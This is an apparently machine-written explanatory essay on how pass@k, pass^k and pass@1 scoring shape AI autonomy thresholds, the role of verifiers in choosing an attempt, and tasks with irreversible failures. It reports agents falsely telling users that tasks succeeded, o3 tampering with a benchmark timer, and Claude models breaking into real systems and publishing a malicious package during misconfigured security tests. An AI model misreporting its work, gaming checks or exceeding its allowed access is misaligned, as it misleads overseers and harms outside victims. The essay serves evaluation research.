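# Pass@k versus consistent success in AI autonomy tests when no verifier can pick the winning attempt

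## Counting attempts: pass@1, pass@k, pass^k and the autonomy line

An autonomy test measures whether an AI system can complete a task without a person steering it. The systems tested are usually agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, query databases or send messages, and that returns the results to the model for its next step. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so test designers must decide how many tries each task gets and what counts as solving it. A common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. This is suitable when someone can identify the successful try. Otherwise, pass@k overstates how often the agent's user will get a successful result. Stricter counting methods give lower scores, and the choice of method can determine whether a model counts as autonomous.

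An attempt here means one complete run of an agent on a task from a fresh start, including any checking and retrying the agent does before it stops. For example, an agent that writes a program, sees it crash and repairs it has made one attempt.

### From a score to a consequence

An autonomy line consists of a suite of tasks, a score on that suite, and a consequence for systems that exceed that score. METR (2024), a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to run the model on the tasks with a suitable token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process) and number of runs, score each run, and combine the results. It also gives example recommendations for how strong safety measures should be at different scores and rates of increase.

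According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the policies AI developers have published also describe capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new protections, and the companies compare test results with those descriptions. Anthropic's policy, for instance, pairs each "Capability Threshold" with a set of "Required Safeguards".

An autonomy line at, say, 60% is incomplete unless the rule also specifies whether the agent gets one attempt at each task or ten, and whether one success in ten attempts is enough.

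### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory it should give the same output every time it gets the same prompt.

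In practice, an agent's results vary between runs even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues with automated tests. The study combined three models with two versions of the surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination on the whole suite ten times. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the hardware, or the way a server groups requests can change which one the model picks. From then on, the model is continuing a different text. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically first differed at the fifth token under the usual temperature and at the 56th under temperature 0.

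A small difference in wording early in a run can change whether it succeeds. In one example, a model called Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the task of adding a method to a component of Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to "search" for the component and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. In the first run, the model looked inside a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

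The test environment also adds variation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer, and that model words the same request differently each time. Scores can also depend on computing resources. In internal experiments at Anthropic, the best- and worst-resourced setups differed by 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks.

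A single run through a suite is therefore a shaky basis for imposing a consequence. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical setups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%, so it would have been above a 30% line on some runs and below it on others.

### The three measures

Call the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds the solve rate, p. Suppose also that attempts are independent, which takes some care to arrange. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, who built a suite of 507 business tasks called Thinkingbox-Bench, reset the database before every attempt so that none inherits another's leftovers. For a single task the measures are then:

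- pass@1 = p, the chance that one attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is 1, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are equal.

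Pass@k and pass^k diverge quickly as k grows. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time and gets five attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, so pass@5 is 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, so pass^5 is 32.8%. Brooker's *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* gives the example of a twenty-sided die. If rolling one particular number counts as a pass, the die has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

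Pass@k comes from code generation, where programmers can run unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as required). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k three years later for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly and repeatedly.

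### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p in advance. A tester runs the agent n times on a task, counts c successes, and estimates from there. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, the standard estimates are:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Of all the possible groups of k runs among the n that took place, the pass@k formula gives the share with at least one success, and the pass^k formula gives the share with only successes. Both therefore need k to be no larger than n.

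Say an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and k is 2. The ten runs form 45 pairs. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 97.8%. In 28 pairs both runs succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62.2%. Putting the observed 80% into the earlier formulas would instead give 96% and 64%. On average, this shortcut understates pass@k and overstates pass^k. Chen and colleagues warn against it for pass@k, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain the upward error for pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

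The standard estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the test. A single estimate can still be far off, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, computes a pass^8 of 2.2% from eight successes in ten runs and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row are all well served. Ten runs are too few to support that interpretation. If the agent's true solve rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. With ten runs and k at 8, the formula can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

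### What a suite average hides

To score a whole suite, the tester calculates the measure for each task and then averages over tasks. The order matters because the average solve rate does not determine pass@k or pass^k. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. But the first agent has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both.

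Real suites lie somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 problems from the MATH collection 10,000 times. Iyengar (2026) analysed the answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. On average the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so ten attempts could hardly have covered more than the remaining two thirds or so. With many more attempts, the model solved most of those 44 at least once. Brown and colleagues report that the share of problems solved at least once rose to 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000. The model is small and dates from 2024, so these percentages don't show what current systems can do, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

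Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect on pass^k, raising it above what the average success rate implies. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the 2024 model GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61%. If every task were equally hard, its pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or just under 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, because some tasks were easy enough for the model to get right nearly every time. Computing either pass@k or pass^k from a published average, without the results for each task, therefore exaggerates the gap between them.

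The pattern holds for models from 2026. Li and colleagues gave each model twenty attempts at every task in their suite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 came out less than one percentage point apart on pass@1, well within the margin of error, and had little else in common:

| Result on 507 business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
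| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 (45.6%) | 68 (13.4%) |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Astra's twenty attempts either all succeeded or all failed on three quarters of the tasks, compared with one fifth for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 can solve nearly every task in the suite some of the time, while Astra solves fewer tasks but solves most of them every time. The percentages in the table's third row are also the unbiased estimates of pass^20. Li and colleagues report 46.9% and 17.6% instead because they use the shortcut formula. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks.

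Extra attempts also cannot make up for a small suite. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and got an average of 48%. The standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) was 7.3 percentage points when they treated the tasks as a sample of a wider class of work. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, which is far too low. The larger figure is the relevant one because an autonomy line is normally meant to apply to work outside the suite.

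### Who judges whether an attempt succeeded

All three measures depend on the grader, the check that scores each attempt. Most graders have information that is unavailable in real use, such as a record of the correct final result. In τ-bench, the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, which Yao and colleagues hide from the agent. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Yao and colleagues concede that the opposite error can occur in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after processing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the store's policy requires.

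An agent has judged its own work by the time it decides to stop and report, and that judgement can be wrong. Anthropic notes that a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

The deployer is the person or organization that runs the agent and uses what it produces. The deployer has no answer key but may have a verifier, which is anything available in real use that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a program, a person, or a trained model that scores attempts (a learned verifier).

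One of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues print in full shows how the three differ. An employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the software returned an error because the employee already had access of some kind. The agent told the employee that it had updated the access and closed the conversation. The grader compared the database with the correct one and found that the new permission was missing, along with a support ticket the agent should have filed. A deployer who read only the agent's messages would have thought the job was done.

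Such cases are common in that suite. Among 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models, 85% ended with the agent signing off and leaving no question open. In 67% the agent had also used a tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error.

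## Why pass@k needs someone who can recognize the successful attempt

A deployer who runs an agent ten times on one task gets ten finished attempts and usually has to pick one to use. If only one of them is right and nobody can tell which, the deployer will probably use a wrong one, yet pass@10 counts the task as solved. The argument against treating pass@k as a measure of autonomy has four premises:

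1. Autonomy is the power to bring about a result without outside help on the part of the work that matters.
2. Pass@k credits a task when the grader finds at least one success among k attempts.
3. In real use the grader is absent.
4. Without any means of telling good attempts from bad ones, the attempt the deployer uses succeeds only at the pass@1 rate.

Pass@k therefore measures autonomy only where the agent or its deployer can recognize a success.

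How pass@k credits a task is a matter of definition. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and others, openly describe it as the score for the best of k attempts, picked by an "oracle" that already knows the unit tests. The claim about the pass@1 rate is arithmetic. The argument is more open to challenge where it assumes that no grader is available, which is false for some kinds of work, and where it defines autonomy, which depends on what counts as help.

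### The selection identity

For the deployer to end up with a correct result, at least one attempt must be correct, and someone or something must choose a correct one. Iyengar writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct attempt exists) × P(a correct attempt is chosen, given that one exists)

Nobody can choose a correct attempt unless one exists, so the probability that the chosen attempt is correct is the probability that a correct attempt exists and is chosen. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the product above.

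The first factor is pass@k. The second is the chance that the chooser picks a correct attempt when one exists, and reporting pass@k alone treats this chance as 1. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection the generation-verification gap. It is zero only if the verifier picks a correct attempt every time one exists.

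Now suppose the deployer has no verifier and picks at random. If c of the k attempts succeeded, the pick is right with probability c/k. On average c equals kp, so the pick is right with probability kp/k, which is p. The number of attempts has dropped out. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as each succeeds with probability p. For an agent with a solve rate of 20% and independent attempts, the two factors look like this:

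| Attempts | A correct attempt exists (pass@k) | A random pick is correct, given that one exists | The delivered result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 29.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 22.4% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 20.0% | 20% |

More attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but they also add failures, so the chance that a randomly picked attempt is a success stays the same.

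The same holds for suite averages. A deployer who picked one of twenty attempts at random would do about equally well with GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, because their pass@1 scores are nearly the same. Kimi-K3's large lead on pass@20 helps only a deployer who can recognize at least some of its successes.

The chooser must also be able to tell when every attempt has failed. At a solve rate of 20%, all ten attempts fail on 10.7% of tasks. A chooser who always selects an attempt will select a failed one on those tasks, and the deployer will have no warning.

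### Codex and AlphaCode

Chen and colleagues, whose paper made pass@k popular, also measured what happens without the oracle. They tested Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems.

Chen and colleagues then considered a programmer who uses the model for autocomplete. The programmer wants only one suggestion and has no unit tests for a function that hasn't been written yet. So for each problem, they chose the attempt with the highest mean log-probability out of 100. This measures how likely the model rated the tokens in its own output, averaged over the length of the program. The chosen program was correct on 44.5% of problems.

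The same 100 attempts therefore scored 77.5% or 44.5%, depending on the selection method. The log-probability rule found a correct program on 57% of the problems that had one (44.5/77.5). It recovered about 7 of the 40 percentage points between a single attempt and pass@100. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly worse than a random pick, so a deployer with a bad selection rule can end up below pass@1.

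Aiming for a high pass@k can also make individual attempts less reliable. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature gives more varied attempts, and the extra failures don't lower pass@100 as long as one attempt succeeds. The settings that maximize pass@100 are therefore wrong for a user who will see only one attempt.

A year later, DeepMind's AlphaCode was tested on programming contests, where a server checks entrants' programs against hidden tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had their models write up to a million programs per problem. Scoring these by pass@k would have meant checking every one against the hidden tests, so they limited the system to ten submissions per problem. Under this measure, called 10@k, the system makes k attempts, selects ten using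 only information a contestant would have, and solves the problem if any of the ten passes. The limit represented the penalty that contests impose on wrong submissions. They also reported pass@k, as an upper bound.

AlphaCode chose which programs to submit in two steps. It first ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. It then ran the remaining programs on inputs that another model had generated, grouped together those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. The idea was that correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

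The best system solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million attempts and ten submissions per problem. When Li, Choi and colleagues submitted ten unfiltered programs at random, the solve rate stayed flat no matter how many programs the models wrote, as expected from the arithmetic. When they filtered and grouped the programs first, the solve rate rose with the number of attempts but stayed well below pass@k.

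The 34.2% still includes some help from the grader, which uses hidden tests to find a correct program among the ten submissions. That is fair in a contest, where entrants learn from the server whether each submission passed. Being able to check more submissions also improved AlphaCode's ranking. Limited to ten submissions per problem, it placed on average in the top 54.3% of entrants across ten contests and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, it placed in the top 48.8% and used 28.8. A programmer who wanted one working program and had no contest server would have done worse than AlphaCode did in either case.

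The gap persists even in tasks with short answers, where selection looks easier. In the MATH experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of the problems at least once, but Iyengar reports that majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, was correct on only about 43%. The model's most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and in those cases more attempts don't correct the vote. Accuracy with learned verifiers can also level off below pass@k.

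### Where the grader is absent and where it is not

OpenAI said it preferred pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real software issues, because the agent doesn't have access to the grader. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code. The grader then runs two groups of tests. One group fails before the repair and passes after it, which shows that the repair works. The other passes before the repair and still passes after it, which shows that the repair has broken nothing else.

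OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, a safety report on two of its models, uses pass@1 as the primary metric on this suite because OpenAI does not count the unit tests as part of the information the model receives. It compares the model to a software engineer, who also has to write a change without knowing the correct tests in advance. OpenAI ran each of 477 tasks four times and averaged the results, which made the estimate steadier without giving the model extra chances to succeed.

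This is a sound description of the job. An engineer can normally run a project's existing tests, which often catch damage to other features, but the tests that show whether the new repair works are usually added with the repair. OpenAI has since dropped the suite for a different reason. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it calls the suite increasingly contaminated (material from it has entered training data) and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The reasoning about pass@1 applies to any suite whose tests the agent and the deployer would not have.

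The same system card makes an exception for coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, where the company treats the tests as information the model has. It also uses pass@12 for capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, so finding the string is a sign of success.

For some work, then, a grader is available in deployment. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. If a proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, the deployer can run the same checker as the test designer. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70-billion-parameter version, and even GPT-4o, on suites of formal proofs and mathematics problems if a perfect verifier picks from its attempts. They add that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof, and that human judgement, the usual substitute, is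 expensive, noisy and hard to scale.

Ordinary programming falls in between, because programmers often have some tests. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how far these go. They had small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family make eight attempts at each problem, chose one attempt using a set of visible tests, and graded the choice with tests held back from the selection. If several attempts passed the visible tests, the one with the highest mean log-probability won, which is the rule Chen and colleagues had tried on its own in 2021. A model with 7 billion parameters and eight attempts then did about as well as, or better than, one with 32 billion parameters and a single attempt:

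| Suite | 7B model, best of 8 by visible tests | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

These gains are real for the deployer, since the held-back tests scored only the chosen program, but they depend on the deployer having tests of similar quality. BigCodeBench has no public tests, so Galanti and colleagues split each task's own tests in two and gave one part to the selector. A user with a new problem would have to write such tests first.

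The model can write the tests instead, but then, as Galanti and colleagues point out, it must also be good at recognizing a correct program. They distinguish three possible failures: the model writes no correct program, its tests fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, or the selection rule combines the test results badly. Pass@k detects only the first of these, while the main problem on BigCodeBench was the second.

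Test designers can also make this distinction less clear by giving the agent a checking tool. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 18,000 times on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. Instructing an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its checking substantially. Results from a test that supplies such a tool carry over to real use only where the deployer can supply one too.

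Brooker accepts pass@k when tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. Those conditions fit a deployer with an automatic grader. In other settings, Brooker expects that a user who sees one success in ten attempts will conclude that the product is junk.

### If a person picks the winner

If the deployer employs someone who can recognize a successful attempt and always picks it whenever there is one, pass@k accurately measures how often the deployer gets a success. It measures the agent's autonomy only if picking the attempt doesn't count as help with the part of the task that matters.

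Existing definitions do not settle whether an agent is autonomous if someone else has to pick out its successful attempt. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, found no standard definition of the term. They describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and they quote definitions from two AI developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is a poor fit for an agent that leaves someone to find the one good result among ten. Anthropic's definition is about a model directing its own process and use of tools. The same agent fits that definition well, because nobody interferes during an attempt.

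Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they count even light supervision as involvement. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user who picks the successful attempt is doing more than observing, so the agent is below the top level.

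Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. If that is right, no success rate measures autonomy itself. But an autonomy threshold in a safety policy usually concerns what an agent could do if someone let it run, which is why the first premise is about a power. The test therefore needs to determine whether the agent could have delivered the result without the picker.

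One argument for calling the agent autonomous is that the picker contributes very little. Choosing one attempt out of 100 conveys at most log₂(100), or 6.6, bits of information, about as much as answering seven yes-or-no questions. The agent produces everything else without hints. Similarly, a client who asks an architect for five designs and builds one of them has not designed the house, and if accepting or rejecting the result counted as help, no human contractor would be autonomous either. Checking a solution is also often much easier than finding one. For example, people who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one obeys the rules.

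One can argue that when a person recognizes the successful attempt, only the model and the person together are autonomous. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares some successes of language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answer. In Kambhampati's example, a person keeps prompting a model until it gives the right plan. The model is guessing and the person knows which guesses are wrong, so the credit for the final accuracy belongs to the person. Kambhampati based his low opinion of models' planning on systems up to GPT-4, but the point about credit does not depend on that opinion.

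Picking from independent attempts is a milder case, since the picker adds no hints. But Kambhampati's question about who certifies the final answer as correct in such arrangements still applies. If a person does, the arrangement fails whenever that person does not know the answer and cannot check it. Those are often the tasks for which a deployer most wants an autonomous agent.

Counting the bits that selection supplies doesn't justify crediting the agent with the success either. A program that prints random characters will eventually print a correct proof, and a perfect picker could find it, but nobody would credit the program with mathematical ability. The lower the solve rate, the more the result depends on selection. Even a few bits can be hard to obtain. Picking the one valid proof out of ten takes at most 3.3 bits, but a specialist may need several weeks to do it.

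Whether pass@k measures the agent's own ability depends on how much skill it takes to recognize a successful attempt. If any user can see within seconds that an attempt worked, for instance because a broken web page now loads, the agent has done the difficult part. Counting the user's glance as help would make the definition of autonomy too strict to be useful. But if recognizing success takes the expertise that the task is supposed to test, the person is supplying that expertise, and pass@k measures the agent and the person together.

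Much professional work is of the second kind. To catch the failed access request described earlier, a reviewer would have had to check the permissions in the database and know that the request also called for a support ticket. Knowing what the request required was a large part of the task. A software patch can likewise look reasonable to a reviewer and still miss the cause of the fault.

Evaluators could test this by giving the attempts to people who lack the relevant skill, allowing them a minute for each, and grading only the attempts they choose. This measures the second factor of the identity for an unskilled picker. If the success rate stays close to pass@k, the agent doesn't need a skilled picker to succeed. A fall towards pass@1 would mean that a skilled picker was needed to supply what the agent lacked.

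Checking many attempts takes time even when each check is easy. A person who checks attempts one by one will need five on average to find the first success if the solve rate is 20%, and a hundred if it is 1%. At a minute each, a hundred checks take more than an hour and a half of a person's time per task, which is hard to reconcile with an agent working on its own. The person and the agent can still be productive together, and they can be dangerous if the person is a malicious expert, so a high pass@k can be a warning sign even where it is a poor measure of autonomy.

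## Tasks where success is obvious, takes effect unaided, or cannot be retried

The value of extra attempts depends on what happens after each one. Pass@k is about right for a proof that a computer can check, because the deployer can keep the one that is accepted and throw away the failures. It is also about right when one of a thousand running copies of an agent wipes a hospital's records, since the hospital is harmed whether or not anyone finds out which copy did it. Pass@k is too high for a payment, where a botched attempt may rule out a second try, and for legal advice, where ten conflicting answers may leave a client no better off than one.

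### Success that shows itself

A captured flag, a proof accepted by Lean, or a program that runs faster shows that the attempt succeeded. In such tasks the deployer can almost always pick a correct attempt if there is one, so pass@k is close to the rate at which the deployer gets a usable result. The deployer still pays for all k attempts.

A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a good example. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

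OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

Those 17 hours made the success obvious, because a computer could then confirm OpenAI's argument, which only specialists could have judged before. If ten groups had returned rival proofs, Lean could have identified the valid ones without a mathematician reading any of them.

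The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so one agent's idea could change what the others did, and the formula for independent attempts does not apply. The effort was closer to a few very large attempts, one per group. It was still scored like pass@k, because one accepted proof was enough and the only loss from a failed group was the computing power it used. OpenAI executives put the cost of computing in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

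The proof is better evidence of ability than of autonomy, because OpenAI's staff stepped in several times. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on, including to the winning group. The ideas came from the agents, but the staff decided where to concentrate effort, which is a part of research that Lean cannot check.

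Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, notes that if a language model writes both the statement and the proof, the check covers only the proof. Someone must compare the statement with the original problem, though a fixed problem needs this only once, regardless of the number of attempts. Yin describes a similar gap in tasks that ask for every solution to an equation. Substituting each proposed solution into the equation shows whether it works, but not whether any are missing.

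Speed measurements are easier to fake. OpenAI's system card for o3, an older model, describes a METR test in which the model had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. At that rate, eight attempts would include at least one tampered run 85% of the time, and a deployer who kept the program with the fastest recorded time would probably keep a fake. METR scored such runs as zero, but a deployer who trusts the timer would not catch them, and more attempts make a tampered run more likely.

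### Success that takes effect without anyone noticing

Pass@k can measure autonomy even where neither the agent nor its deployer can recognize a success, so the previous section's conclusion was too strong. Recognition matters when someone has to choose one attempt and discard the others. If every attempt acts directly on the world, a single success brings about the result without anyone having to choose it.

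Suppose each copy of an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing some lasting harm, and the copies act independently. The chance that at least one of m copies does it is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is the pass@k formula with m in place of k:

| Copies running | Chance that at least one does the harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

If a model has a pass@1 of 0.1% on a harmful task, a thousand deployed copies that each try it once would more likely than not cause the harm. That rate looks like inability in testing, because a tester who makes ten attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no harm. The tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

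Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they may not act independently. In the extreme case, every copy acts harmfully under the same rare condition, such as a misleading news item, and none does otherwise. If that condition has a 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance of any harm is also 0.1%, however many copies are running, but if it occurs, a thousand copies would all act harmfully at once. The expected number of harmful acts among a thousand copies is one, the same as if each copy independently had a 0.1% chance of acting harmfully. A safety rule therefore has to account for how failures cluster as well as how often they happen.

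The chance of harm also varies with what people ask the model to do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query i its own probability, p_i, of producing the unwanted behaviour. If each of n queries runs once, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). This chance can be high even when every p_i is low.

Testers cannot run billions of queries before a release, so Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from a much smaller set. They measure p for each query, take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for a larger deployment.

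In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 queries would be. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad output were less accurate, typically off by a factor of about 20 when based on 1,000 queries. The study tested text answers and multiple-choice questions rather than agents at work, and it assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones. Even so, such a forecast is more informative than a small test in which nothing went wrong.

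Dangerous instructions do not take effect entirely by themselves. A user can tell an answer from a refusal but may not know whether the instructions work. A single leak may still matter to a defender, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as withstanding n attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

AI models have already caused harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which a configuration mistake gave Claude models internet access, despite prompts stating that they had none. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. In one of them, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about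 an hour. Neither Anthropic, its testing partner, nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic first said the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it now judges that they were too ready to dismiss evidence to the contrary. The victims' losses did not depend on what the models believed, and the harmful runs took effect without anyone having to pick them out.

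Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including a break-in. But four of the six came from a single exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Because the risk was concentrated in a few badly prepared exercises, checking the network settings might have been more useful than taking a larger random sample.

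### When a failed attempt ends the series

Some failures make success impossible from then on. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends in ruin with probability d, and otherwise fails harmlessly, leaving the next attempt with the same odds. Let P be the chance of eventual success with no limit on attempts. The agent either succeeds at once or fails harmlessly and starts again from the same position, so

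P = p + (1 − p − d)P

and therefore

P = p/(p + d).

With a limit of k attempts, the chance of success is this figure multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − d)^k. For an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts:

| Chance of ruin per attempt (d) | Success within 10 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 62.6% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
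| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A test that restored the environment after every failure would report a pass@10 of 65.1% for every row. In the last row, every failure ruins the task, so the agent has only one chance and its success rate is pass@1. With unlimited attempts, the success rate depends only on the ratio of p to d. To succeed 90% of the time, an agent must be nine times as likely to succeed on an attempt as to ruin the task.

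The calculation also assumes that the agent stops once it succeeds. An agent that cannot recognize a success may carry on and spoil it.

Other tasks limit the number of attempts. If a system locks after three wrong passwords, an agent with a 10% chance per guess has a 27.1% chance of getting in, and its pass@10 is irrelevant.

The value of d depends on the task and is often hard to estimate. A first step is to identify the actions the agent could not undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own, and gives sending an email and posting in public as examples.

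 The *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* list also includes deleting a file from storage that someone else controls.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The paper's draft ratings put 115 of 536 tools that agents can use in the least reversible of five classes. When one author reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class.

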